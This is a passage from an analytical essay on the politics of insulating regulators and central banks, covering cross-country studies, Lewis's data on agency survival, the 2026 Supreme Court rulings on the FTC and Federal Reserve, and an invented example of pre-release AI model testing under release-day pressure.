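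The terms of office also protected the regime's policy. A president who served four years could expect to fill only two of the five seats, and needed the consent of a Senate in which the outgoing regime had appointed nine members.

The regime negotiated the membership of the first board with the opposition rather than trying to fill all five seats itself, which suggests that it wanted more than friends in charge. The regime's side included Enrique Seguel, an army general and former finance minister, and the opposition's included the economist Roberto Zahler. Andrés Bianchi, whom both sides accepted, became president of the bank. The regime may have reasoned that the new government would be less likely to attack a board it had helped to choose. The opposition also had reason to cooperate, because it needed to show investors that democracy would not bring back the inflation of 1973.

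Credible commitment helps to explain why Chile's opposition accepted the central bank law, while fear of rivals better explains why the regime passed it when it did. An observer who knew only that the new democratic leaders supported low inflation could easily misjudge who had wanted the law and why.

Boylan also applied the argument to Mexico, which made its central bank autonomous in 1993, but that case is less clear. The governing party did not lose the presidency until 2000, and in 1993 it was trying to secure a free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada, so it also had reason to impress foreign investors. Chile and Mexico both adopted the reform, so a stronger test of Boylan's argument would include authoritarian governments that expected defeat but left the central bank under political control.

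## Judging other regulators from cross-country evidence

Enough records survive from Britain and Chile to work out why each made its central bank independent. Few people have studied the origins of telecoms, electricity or food regulators in as much detail, so political scientists usually compare many of them at once. They score how independent each regulator is on paper and check whether high scores go with certain industries, frequent changes of government, or something else. Several researchers have borrowed their measures from Gilardi, whose 2005 comparison covers regulators of telecoms, electricity, financial markets, competition, medicines, food safety and the environment.

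### Scoring independence

Gilardi asked officials at each regulator about facts written in its statutes and scored the answers under five equally weighted headings. The table applies his scheme to an invented electricity regulator.

| Heading | What the law provides | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Five-year term (0.60); the whole government appoints (0.25); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post allowed (1); one renewal (0.50); no requirement that the head be independent (0) | 0.50 |
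| Board | The same, except that parliament and government share the appointments (0.75) | 0.59 |
| Relations with politicians | The law states that the agency is independent (1); it reports yearly to government and parliament for information only (0.67 each); the government may overturn decisions under certain conditions (0.33) | 0.67 |
| Money and organisation | Fees from the industry (1); a court of auditors checks the budget (0.67); the agency decides its own structure (1) and staffing (1) | 0.92 |
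| Powers | The agency shares regulation with the government (0.25) | 0.25 |

The regulator's total is 0.585, well above the average of 0.41 for real regulators. Suppose parliament lets the minister dismiss the head and the board at will and reverse any decision. If the questions under each heading count equally, the score falls only to 0.52, because the regulator still collects its own fees and hires its own staff. It would still look more independent than most regulators, even though investors would have little reason to trust it.

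In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) admit that the scheme is to some extent arbitrary. They also report that a measure Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop derived statistically from the data correlated quite strongly with the original scores. The index is probably good enough for comparing large groups of regulators, but it is a poor guide to any single agency, where one clause can matter more than the rest of the statute.

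### Measuring the risk of replacement

Gilardi calculates replacement risk by dividing the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of governments' party make-up over seven years by the number of years that governments last. Suppose we score governments from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a country has a centre-right government (4) for three years and a centre-left one (2) for four. The standard deviation is about 1, so the risk is about 0.25 if governments last four years and about 0.5 if they last two.

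Between 1960 and 2000 the average ran from 0.03 in Austria to 0.57 in France, with Norway near the middle at about 0.25.

The formula can be badly wrong about a particular government. By 1996 the Conservatives had governed Britain for seventeen years, so a calculation based on the previous seven years would put John Major's risk of losing office at zero, even though he was far behind in the polls. Including later years would correct this, but only by using an election result that ministers could not have known.

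### What the 2005 comparison found

In Gilardi's simplest model, a regulator's score is

0.047 + 0.324U + 0.220F + 1.489R − 1.899R² − 0.063V

U is 1 for telecoms and electricity regulators, F is 1 for financial market and competition regulators, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are therefore 0 for regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment, usually called social regulators. R is replacement risk, and V is an index of veto players that is close to zero in an average country. In a country with Norway's replacement risk and an average number of veto players, the formula gives about 0.62 for a telecoms regulator and 0.30 for a food regulator.

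This gap is the best evidence for credible commitment, because both regulators face the same elections. It is also large on a scale where no regulator scored above 0.83.

The figures for replacement risk are harder to interpret. Independence peaks at a replacement risk of 1.489 ÷ (2 × 1.899), or about 0.39, which is above the average of 0.25 but below the maximum of 0.57. Replacement risk adds about 0.04 to the independence score at Austria's level, 0.25 at Norway's, 0.29 at the peak and 0.23 at France's. Independence therefore rises by 0.25 and then falls by 0.06. Both explanations predict the rise, so only the small fall favours political uncertainty over credible commitment.

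Even that fall depends on how one measures veto players. The three common datasets are one by the political scientist George Tsebelis, one by Witold Henisz, and the World Bank's Database of Political Institutions. Gilardi averaged them for his main results and also tried each separately.

| Measure of veto players | Replacement risk at the peak | Is the fall statistically significant? | Do more veto players go with less independence? |
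|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 0.39 | Yes | Yes |
| Henisz | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Tsebelis | 0.64 | No | Yes |
| World Bank | 0.40 | No | Not significantly |

With Tsebelis's measure, the peak lies beyond France, so independence never declines across the range of the data. Henisz's dataset correlates at only 0.36 and 0.24 with the other two, though all three are supposed to measure nearly the same thing. The gap between utility and social regulators stays at about 0.32 whichever dataset Gilardi uses.

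Replacement risk has one value per country, so the 106 regulators provide only 17 different values. The averages also include years after some of the regulators were set up.

Gilardi also tried a two-stage model, which separates whether a country has an agency from how independent that agency is. Replacement risk and veto players helped to predict whether an agency existed. Among the 83 agencies that existed, only being a utility regulator made a significant difference to the independence score. Gilardi warns against trusting this model because it works badly when the same variables appear in both stages. Still, the results suggest that politics may matter more to whether governments create agencies than to what they write in the statutes.

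### When governments create regulators

Gilardi's study of when governments created independent regulators covers the same seven fields from about 1950 to 2002, during which governments created 77 such regulators. He calculated a government's immediate risk of being replaced separately for each year, instead of using the forty-year average. He used a country's long-run average only to judge how soon a defeated government might return.

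The estimates for countries with few veto players support the political-uncertainty explanation, but not very strongly. Among governments with poor prospects of an early return, the yearly chance of creating a regulator rises from 1% when replacement risk is low to 7% when it is high. Among those with good prospects, it rises from 3% to 6%. The increase is larger for governments that expect a long time in opposition, as de Figueiredo's model predicts, but at high risk the two groups differ by only one percentage point.

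The results for utilities fit credible commitment. Privatisation raises the yearly chance from 4% to 14%. Opening a market to competition raises it from almost nothing to 10% where there are few veto players, but has no visible effect where there are many. Opening a market also had less effect under right-wing governments than under left-wing ones. This may be because investors trusted the left less, so left-wing governments had more need to reassure them, as Labour did in 1997.

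But European law had a large effect. A 1997 directive required member states that kept a big stake in a telecoms company to separate ownership from regulation. Two years later, at least eight of the fifteen member states still owned more than half of their main operator. Gilardi estimates that the directive raised the yearly chance of a new regulator from 3% to 42%. The European Union may have been trying to reassure investors, since few companies want to compete with a firm whose owner writes the rules. But a government that set up a telecoms regulator in 1998 may simply have been obeying the directive, just as others changed their central bank laws because of the Maastricht Treaty.

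Imitation mattered too. The yearly chance that a government would set up an independent regulator was 3% when a tenth of the possible regulators in a similar field existed, and 33% when nine-tenths did. Gilardi interprets this as a sign that governments came to see independent regulators as the normal way to do things. He could not rule out that they were learning from each other's experience, because he counted regulators but did not measure how well they worked.

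### Why central banks differ

In his 2007 article, Gilardi compared the regulators with central banks in the same 17 countries, using central bank laws that predated the Maastricht Treaty. Regulators were more independent where replacement risk was higher and there were fewer veto players. For central banks, both relationships were reversed.

One sentence in the results says that central banks were more independent where replacement risk was high. This must be a slip, because the introduction and conclusion both say the opposite. The next sentence also says the finding cannot be reconciled with political uncertainty, which would make no sense if independence had risen with risk.

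The 2007 article tests only for a straight-line relationship between replacement risk and independence, so it cannot confirm the fall that Gilardi reported for regulators in 2005.

Perhaps the real division is between fields where investors need promises and fields where they don't. In that case, telecoms and electricity regulators should resemble central banks. Gilardi checked this by analysing them together, and found that they still differed from central banks in both respects. He suggests two other explanations:

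- Countries with many veto players may happen to have publics that dislike inflation. The link between veto players and central bank independence would then be a coincidence, and regulators would show the true relationship. But he cites a study by Eelke de Jong in which the link survived after allowing for cultural attitudes.
- Mark Hallerberg's argument about control and responsibility could explain why coalitions and federal states prefer independent central banks. It relies on features of economic policy that don't apply to food safety or telecoms, so it leaves the regulators to be explained separately.

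Neither suggestion explains why central banks were less independent where governments changed more often. The small number of countries may be part of the reason. France had the highest replacement risk, and its government controlled monetary policy until 1994. In Germany power rarely changed hands, and the Bundesbank had been independent since 1957. A few countries like these can produce a pattern in a sample of 17, even if politicians didn't consider replacement risk.

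### Thirty-three French bodies

Comparing agencies within one country holds the constitution constant. *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?* (Elgie and McMenamin, 2004) scored 33 independent French bodies, from the banking regulator to a commission on doping in sport. Half of each score depended on how secure the head and board were, and the other half on the body's powers.

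The French President, for example, appointed the head of the telecoms regulator, ART, which scored 0, and shared the appointment of its board with the leaders of the two chambers of parliament, which scored 0.25. The head and the board each scored 0.8 for six-year terms, 1 because members could not serve again and 1 because they could not be dismissed. These eight scores average 0.73. ART also had all five powers on the list, including issuing licences and imposing sanctions, so it scored 1 for powers and 0.87 overall. Only the broadcasting regulator scored as high. The Cinema Ombudsman scored lowest, at 0.17.

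The ten bodies that Elgie and McMenamin coded as market regulators average 0.66, and the other 23 average 0.42. Elgie and McMenamin attribute the difference to credible commitment, since the regulators' markets had recently opened to private firms. But an ombudsman has less need to issue licences or impose sanctions than a telecoms regulator does, so part of the gap may come from differences in the bodies' tasks.

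Independence was also somewhat higher where the law reserved a larger share of board seats for people with relevant expertise. Elgie and McMenamin use this share to measure how complex a field is. The result is only weakly significant. A government might also reserve seats for experts because it is worried about its opponents, since Moe thought founders would use professionals to keep rivals out.

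Elgie and McMenamin (2004) found no sign that political uncertainty or veto players mattered. Their index of uncertainty combines the time until the next election, the number of elections in the previous ten years, and how often those elections moved power between left and right. The index is better than a national average because it measures uncertainty at the time each body was created. However, the 2004 paper gives ART two different uncertainty scores, 0.77 in the worked example and 0.12 in the data, so the measure may contain errors. They reached the same conclusion in the published version (Elgie and McMenamin 2005).

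Perhaps politicians did not care enough about these bodies to protect them from rivals. The newspaper *Le Monde* devoted 209 words a month to articles with the broadcasting regulator's name in the headline and 46 to those naming the data protection commission. The average for the other 31 bodies was 4.4. With only two prominent bodies, Elgie and McMenamin could not test this idea properly.

All the French bodies also existed already. Fear of rivals may affect whether a government creates an independent body but not how much independence the body gets, as in Gilardi's two-stage model. If so, a study of this kind would miss the effect of this fear.

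### Agencies by habit

Governments may also design new agencies the way their country always has. Yesilkagit and Christensen (2010), in *Institutional Design and Formal Autonomy*, examined 293 regulatory agencies created in Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark between 1945 and 2000. History and administrative tradition explained the agencies' design well, while political uncertainty and conflict over policy explained almost none of it.

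The Swedish medicines regulator's surprisingly high score could be due to tradition, since Swedish ministers have long been unable to tell agencies in any field how to decide individual cases. If so, there is no need to assume that ministers were trying to avoid blame for unsafe drugs.

Tradition explains less well why electricity and food regulators differ within one country, or why so many European governments changed their habits after the mid-1980s. The three countries may also be poor places to look for evidence that governments insulate agencies out of fear of their rivals. Coalitions and minority governments are common in all three, so a new government can seldom undo its predecessor's work alone.

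### Choosing between a central bank and a committee

After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments had to decide who should guard against risks to the financial system as a whole, for example by making banks hold more capital during a boom. Moschella and Pinto, in *The multi-agencies dilemma of delegation*, compared 53 countries. Thirty-four gave the job to the central bank alone, and 19 gave it to a committee or divided it among several regulators.

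Moschella and Pinto expected governments that feared for their future to want more control, since easy credit can win votes. They also reasoned that politicians can control one agency more easily than several. As political uncertainty rises from one standard deviation below average to one above, the estimated probability of choosing the central bank alone increases from 0.49 to 0.76. Governments were also less likely to choose the central bank if it was already very independent.

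On this reading, a government in danger of losing office wants to use its power while it can, whereas Moe expected such a government to give up some power to protect its policies. Both could be true at different times. In the earlier calculation, a group that could choose when to insulate an agency did best by keeping control until just before it left office.

But it is not clear that committees are harder to control. The Treasury Secretary chairs the American committee and the finance minister chairs the French one, so both governments kept a direct say that they would have lacked if the central bank had done the job alone. If such arrangements are common, governments facing uncertainty gave up control when they chose the central bank, which would support Moe. The preference for less independent central banks, however, supports Moschella and Pinto's interpretation. Testing this directly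 would require recording which committees ministers sit on.

Expertise also had a large effect. Central banks that already supervised commercial banks were 27 percentage points more likely to get the job alone, and those that regularly published financial stability reports were 47 points more likely. Governments may therefore have wanted competence as much as control.

### Latin America, and what happens in practice

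Not all of the European findings hold in Latin America. In *Agencies' formal independence and credible commitment in the Latin American regulatory state*, Pavón Mediano (2020) analysed 104 regulators in eight countries and 13 sectors. Privatisation made no significant difference to independence, and utility regulators were no more independent than other economic regulators. In Gilardi's simplest model for Europe, utility regulators scored about 0.10 higher for independence than other economic regulators. European law, which did not apply in Latin America, may explain part of that difference.

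Latin American regulators, like European central banks, were more independent in countries with more veto players. The difference between central banks and regulators that puzzled Gilardi therefore does not hold everywhere. Pavón Mediano suggests that investors in developing countries need both an independent agency and laws that politicians find hard to change.

Another problem is that all these scores come from statutes. Jordana and Ramió, in *Delegation, Presidential Regimes, and Latin American Regulatory Agencies*, compared the fixed terms of telecoms and finance regulators with how long their heads served, and found that heads systematically resigned early. If politicians who wrote a six-year term into law expected the head to leave with the president, they gave up much less control than the statute suggests. Gilardi's index may therefore exaggerate how much some governments meant to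 bind themselves or their successors.

Statutes can overstate or understate how independent European regulators are in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti present data on 16 regulators, covering factors such as partisan appointments, contacts with politicians and political influence over the budget. Formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in independence in practice, though with 16 cases the true relationship could be much stronger. The Swedish finance regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less independent than their statutes implied, while the German finance regulator was more so. *The degree of commitment to regulator independence*, which covers telecoms in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries, found that independence improved the industry's performance and that purely legal measures appeared to understate the benefit.

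### The missing evidence on motive

All of these studies infer what politicians wanted from the industry, the country's electoral history or the wording of the law, rather than measuring it. The inference is most convincing for the gap between utilities and social regulators in Europe, which holds in every version of Gilardi's 2005 model. It is much weaker for political uncertainty, where the results depend on the measure of veto players, the choice of countries, and whether the study covers new or existing agencies.

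Researchers could learn more about motive by following the same parties over time, as de Figueiredo did with state legislatures and the line-item veto. For each new regulator, they could record what the polls predicted, which groups asked for independence, how the opposition voted and whom the government appointed first.

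## Judging whether the insulation will last

A government gains little from insulating an agency if the people it wanted to stop, whether its own ministers or its rivals, can easily undo the insulation. It helps to list everyone who could undo it and check whether anyone the government wanted to stop could do so alone.

### Four ways to undo it

A later government can repeal the agency's law, dismiss its officials, cut its budget, or bypass it by leaving posts empty or giving its work to someone else. The table shows who could do each of these things to two American bodies after the rulings of June 2026.

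| | Federal Reserve Board | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal the law | Congress with the President, or two-thirds of each chamber without | The same |
| Dismiss members | The President, for cause, after notice and a chance to reply; courts can review the decision | The President, at will |
| Cut the budget | Nobody, unless Congress first changes the law, because the Fed sets its own budget | Congress, every year |
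| Bypass the body | Difficult for interest rates, because the Board's members hold seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets them | The President can leave seats empty, and the Justice Department also enforces competition law |

The two laws are equally hard to repeal. But a President who dislikes what the FTC is doing can change it by dismissing the agency's members, without repealing anything. Someone who only counted veto players would miss this, because the number of veto players mainly affects how hard repeal is.

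Blocking one of the four routes makes the insulation only somewhat more likely to last. If each route has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year, the insulation has about a 45% chance of lasting ten years. Ruling out dismissal completely raises this to about 55%, and a determined rival would probably put more effort into the other three routes. Ruling out three of the four raises it to about 82%.

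How long insulation lasts also depends on whether the law expires. Veto players normally protect an existing law, but if the law needs renewing, any one of them can end it by refusing. The Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), recounted how America's first two national banks ended this way. Congress let the First Bank's charter run out in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's in 1832. Most of the banks' directors answered only to private shareholders, but this did not protect the banks when their charters needed renewing.

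### Do insulated agencies live longer?

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) followed 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them, or 59%, had ended. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished or substantially reorganised it, but not if it only renamed or moved it. Another agency usually took over an ended agency's work, so the study measures how long organisations last, not how long policies do.

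Lewis recorded several features that limit a president's control and estimated how each was related to an agency's lifespan. The model treats an agency that still existed at the end of 1997 as having lasted at least until then. It accounts for an agency's size, whether it was temporary, what kind of work it did, and whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when the agency began.

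| Feature | Share of agencies | Typical lifespan, compared with similar agencies | Chance of lasting fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by executive action | 42% | 1.6 times as long | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exempt from the White House budget office's normal review | 9% | 4.1 times as long | About 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 14% | 1.5 times as long | About 35%, against 25% |
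| Limits on members from one party | 5% | 3.2 times as long | More than twice as high |

The lifespans in the third column follow from Lewis's coefficients. The model uses the logarithm of lifespan, so the coefficient of 1.16 for party limits implies that agencies with these limits typically last about 3.2 times (e^1.16) as long as those without them. Agencies that Congress had shielded from presidents' powers to reorganise the government had an even longer estimated lifespan, but only one of them ended, so that estimate is unreliable.

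Fixed terms are the closest of these features to for-cause protection, which Lewis did not record separately. Their result is the weakest, significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Lewis also found that agencies run by boards typically lasted half as long as those with a single head. By these estimates, an agency with a board and fixed terms but none of the other features lasts about 0.8 times as long as a similar agency with neither. Adding party limits raises this to about 2.5 times.

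In a second model, Lewis followed political changes from year to year. An agency's risk of ending was about 65% higher when a different party held the White House than when the agency began, and about 60% higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Founders were right to fear their rivals, because agencies were most at risk when those rivals could act.

Insulated agencies are harder to abolish, but Lewis argued that they also last longer because Congress has less desire to abolish them. The views of the typical member of Congress change more slowly than the White House changes hands, so an agency that presidents can't redirect stays closer to what Congress wants. Fixed terms and party limits do little to make abolition harder, so their link to longer survival supports this argument. But Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies and had to assume that insulated agencies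 stayed closer to what Congress wanted.

The study also can't show that the features caused agencies to last longer, because Congress may have given those features to agencies that already had strong support. An agency can also survive after losing its independence. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that a president needed only about two years, on average, to win control of the National Labor Relations Board by appointing its members. The Board still exists, but a founder who wanted to keep it out of presidents' control would not consider that a success.

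Founders can change their minds too. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways because transport "should be no political football". As President he complained that transport policy was fragmented, and came to support a single department under his own control.

### How the FTC lost its protection

The FTC Act allowed a President to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey without giving any of these reasons, and in *Humphrey's Executor* the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and exercised no executive power. For ninety years, Congress relied on that decision when it created other commissions.

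President Trump then dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without cause. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person, the President. Officials who use part of that power must therefore answer to the President, who must be able to dismiss them. The FTC administers some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies on behalf of the United States. Roberts wrote that an agency always exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties.

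Slaughter replied that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it designed these agencies. The majority saw that reliance as the problem, because officials who are free of the President often become more subservient to Congress. It treated this as a reason to end the agencies' protection, whereas Lewis had used much the same claim about whom insulated agencies please to explain why they survive.

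Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service, they pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal, that early Americans disagreed about it, and that independent agencies date back to 1887. They also predicted "chaos" over what the majority left undecided, including protection from dismissal for judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, lower-ranking officials and perhaps ordinary civil servants.

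Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. But Congress can't easily take the powers back, because a president would probably veto the bill. The agencies' founders have therefore lost the independence they bargained for without a repeal, and their rivals can still use the powers. Terry Moe thought founders feared this outcome most.

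### Why the Fed kept its protection

*Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, began in August 2025. William Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, wrote a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. President Trump called on her to resign less than half an hour after Pulte posted the letter, and fired her five days later. No President had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook's term was due to run until 2038.

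Roberts wrote this opinion too. The Court let Cook stay in office while her case continued, on the narrow ground that the President had not given her proper notice and a chance to reply. In reaching that decision, it held that courts can review a President's reasons, that "cause" requires something substantial, and that a judge can keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. It also held that the protection is constitutional, although the administration had not disputed this.

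Parts of the opinion closely resemble the commitment explanation. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that to solve the problem, Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, wanted private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He feared that even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit.

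This account passes the first three checks for self-binding. Congress faced a predictable temptation, lenders had to believe the promise, and the directors were largely out of the government's reach. The account is weaker on the fourth check, whether a government would lose by taking the power back. Roberts partly blamed Jackson's campaign against the Second Bank for the country's financial panics over the next eighty years, but Jackson himself easily won re-election.

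The majority also used the logic of commitment to interpret the word "cause". A governor who knew that any past misstep could justify dismissal might vote differently. People also have to believe that the Fed is independent, so the majority wanted to protect the appearance of independence as well as the fact. Justice Jackson went further in a separate opinion, citing former Treasury secretaries who argued that "effective monetary policy requires a commitment" to long-term goals.

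But the majority justified the constitutional exception by historical tradition. The founders had kept their national banks free of presidential control, and the majority saw the Fed as continuing that tradition. If a commitment problem were enough, Congress could also protect a regulator that has to reassure investors in power stations. The *Slaughter* majority offered no such exception. The Court therefore accepted commitment as an explanation of why Congress created independent banks, but not as a general reason for allowing independent agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for Founding-era parallels when it judges other exceptions. Such parallels may be hard to find for newer kinds of agency.

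### The case against the historical argument

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the tradition does not fit the Fed. The Fed's designers admired the German central bank and thought the American tradition was primitive. The first two national banks provided banking services to the government, but they did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as their lender of last resort. The Fed's Board can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking reporting rules, and it sets limits on debit-card fees. Thomas concluded that under *Slaughter* the President may dismiss anyone who holds such powers.

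Roberts answered that the Fed can have more power than the early banks did, as long as it respects the principle behind them, that monetary policy should be free of political interference. This reply is fair on monetary policy but weak on debit cards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. From the other side, the *Slaughter* dissenters had asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

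Thomas was the only justice to say that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional. Barrett thought the Court should not have decided the matter, because the administration had conceded it and neither side had argued it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, would have ruled only on the two issues that the trial judge had decided, both of which he thought favoured the President.

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three votes for the Fed came from justices who would have protected the FTC too. If one of the five left the Court, the Fed's protection could depend on a new justice or on the three who declined to give a view. Courts do not often abandon a recent precedent about an institution this important, but the Court did abandon *Humphrey's Executor*, which had stood since 1935.

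### Giving the Fed new tasks

In a footnote, the *Cook* majority limited the exception. It upheld the Fed "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities", but did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Barrett asked whether this means the Fed may keep powers that have little to do with monetary policy simply because it already has them. The wording suggests it may, at least for now.

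New tasks are riskier. Requiring banks to hold more capital in a boom is close to monetary policy because it affects how much they lend, but policing misleading advertisements is not. A legislator who gave the Fed the job of licensing AI systems so that the Fed's protection would cover it would be relying on an arrangement the majority expressly declined to approve.

If Congress went too far, a court might strike down only the new power. Or it might decide that the Board had become an ordinary executive agency, and the governors could then lose their protection even when they set interest rates. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the law that the new power lapses if a court finds it incompatible with the governors' protection, but no court has tested such a clause for the Fed.

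### Pressure on the Fed after the ruling

The President can no longer dismiss governors just by declaring that there is cause. Other ways to put pressure on them remain:

- The President can try again to fire Cook. She must receive an explanation of the evidence and a deadline for replying, but an exchange of documents is enough. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations are true or would justify dismissal.
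- Accusations can be costly even if they fail. Cook spent ten months in court without a final decision, and other governors could see what had happened to her. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed over his testimony about building repairs. Powell called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates.
- Presidents choose new governors, with the Senate's consent. Terms last fourteen years and one of the seven normally ends every two years, so a President can expect to fill two seats in four years. Early resignations add more. In September 2025 Stephen Miran joined the Board while on leave from his job as head of the President's Council of Economic Advisers.
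- The Board can suspend or remove officers of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whose presidents share in decisions on interest rates. A President who had appointed a majority of the Board might use it to influence them as well.
- Presidents can still call, flatter and criticise, as Nixon did with Arthur Burns.
- Congress can rewrite the Fed's goals, define "cause" more loosely or abolish the protection.

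A President needs the Senate's help to fill seats and Congress's help to change the law, so those methods are slow. A President can use investigations and public attacks without that help, and they may do more damage to the appearance of independence, which Hamilton and the *Cook* majority thought essential.

### What an American legislature can still use

Congress can still create bodies with no executive power. The *Slaughter* majority left that part of *Humphrey's Executor* standing and said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Such a body could collect data, investigate accidents or publish forecasts, as the Congressional Budget Office does. Its advice may be enough if the government faces only a mild temptation and depends on the adviser for facts, as Ludema and Olofsgård found. But this protects a body only from the President, not from Congress, which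 closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. How far such a body could go in forcing companies to hand over information is also untested, because the majority declined to define the limits of executive power.

Another possibility is a private body under public supervision, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The President doesn't appoint the Authority's board. But courts have tended to accept such arrangements because a public agency has final authority, and after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss that agency's members at will. The President can then put pressure on the private body through its supervisor, so the body is only partly insulated. Courts also haven't settled how much enforcement Congress can hand to private bodies. Federal appeals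 courts have disagreed about a private authority that polices horse racing.

Congress can keep limits on how many members come from one party, but these limits do much less without protection from dismissal, because a President can dismiss the other party's members and not replace them. The FTC should have five members from more than one party, but according to the National Law Review, the *Slaughter* ruling left it with two, both from the President's party. Lewis's strong result for party limits comes from a period when many boards with such limits also had members who were protected from dismissal, so it may not hold now. Courts might also find that the limits themselves intrude on the President's power to choose subordinates, a question *Slaughter* did not decide.

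Party limits become more useful if Congress also sets a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for the agency to act. The Congressional Research Service mentions this option, as well as requiring more than a bare majority of votes. Suppose a board has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and four members must be present. A President who dismisses everyone outside their own party can't run the board with the remaining three. The Senate would also have some control, because it could refuse to confirm replacements.

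A quorum requirement protects a policy only if the policy stays in force when the board can't act. If companies need the board's permission to sell a product, the restriction stays in place when the board lacks a quorum, because it can't grant permission. But if companies may sell until the board forbids it, a President who opposes regulation has a strong incentive to leave seats empty. Founders who impose a quorum requirement therefore need to decide what rule will apply when the board lacks a quorum.

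Detailed procedures are more legally secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies act, such as a duty to consult the public before issuing a regulation. These rules slow down a new President, but they also slow down the agency's founders. Outsiders can enforce many of them in court. If a legislature can write the policy itself into the law, as with a price formula, the agency has less to decide, so dismissing its officials changes less.

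The *Slaughter* rule doesn't apply to state agencies, because it comes from the part of the US Constitution that concerns the President. States can protect their own officials as far as their own constitutions allow. The governor of California, for example, appoints the five members of the state's Public Utilities Commission to staggered six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house and for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. That is stronger protection than the FTC ever had. However, a state has limited power over companies elsewhere. Federal law also overrides state law where the two conflict, so Congress and the President together can still take away much of a state commission's work.

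## Which explanation fits insulating AI safety rules

The enforcer of an AI safety rule, whether a state commission, a federal agency or a private board, will face its hardest decisions when a company has a finished model and wants to sell it. A government might hand those decisions to someone else because it expects to give in at that point, or because it expects the next President to scrap the rule. The United States has not yet insulated any body that can block an AI model, so the evidence has to come from proposals and from what happened to uninsulated rules.

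### Release day

The following numbers are invented. A law requires developers to let a government laboratory test each powerful model before release. The test prevents expected harm of 10, for example by revealing that a model would help people attack hospital computers, and the delay causes a loss of 6. The test is therefore worth having when judged in advance. But on release day the delay would cause a loss of 12, because the developer has signed up customers and a competitor may be about to launch. Since 12 is more than 10, the government waives the test.

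Developers can foresee this. Suppose the extra safety work needed to pass the test costs 2. A developer that expected the government to enforce the test would pay for the work to avoid failing. One that expects a waiver skips the work to save the money, much as settlers build on the flood plain because they expect levees. The public then gets neither an enforced test nor the extra safety work.

This example passes the first check for self-binding because the same officials change course without learning anything new. It also passes the second because developers must believe the promise when they decide how much to spend on preparation. It is less certain that real governments would behave this way.

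There is some evidence that companies give in to the temptation to weaken safety rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut the time it spent on testing before release. But companies do not always give in. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic decided its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. A government also earns less from a release than the developer does, so it may be less tempted.

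The third and fourth checks depend on the design. The tester must care less about release-day pressure than the government does, and the government must lose more than it gains by overriding the tester. In the example, the government gains only 2 by waiving the test, so a public dispute over an ignored warning might be enough to stop it. If the loss from delay were 30 on release day, the gain would be 20 and the restraint would have to be much stronger.

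Advice might also be enough, as Ludema and Olofsgård found for mild temptations. Suppose the harm that the test would prevent varies from model to model and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. A government that knows only the average, 10, waives the test every time, because the delay causes a loss of 12. If an adviser looks briefly at each model and reports that the harm is above 6, the government's best guess rises to 13, so it enforces the test although the adviser has no power. If the loss from delay were 15 on release day, advice would fail. This method needs an adviser who knows something the government does not. AI evaluators meet that condition better than the Bank of England did before 1997, since few officials can judge a new model themselves.

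### When a waiver is justified

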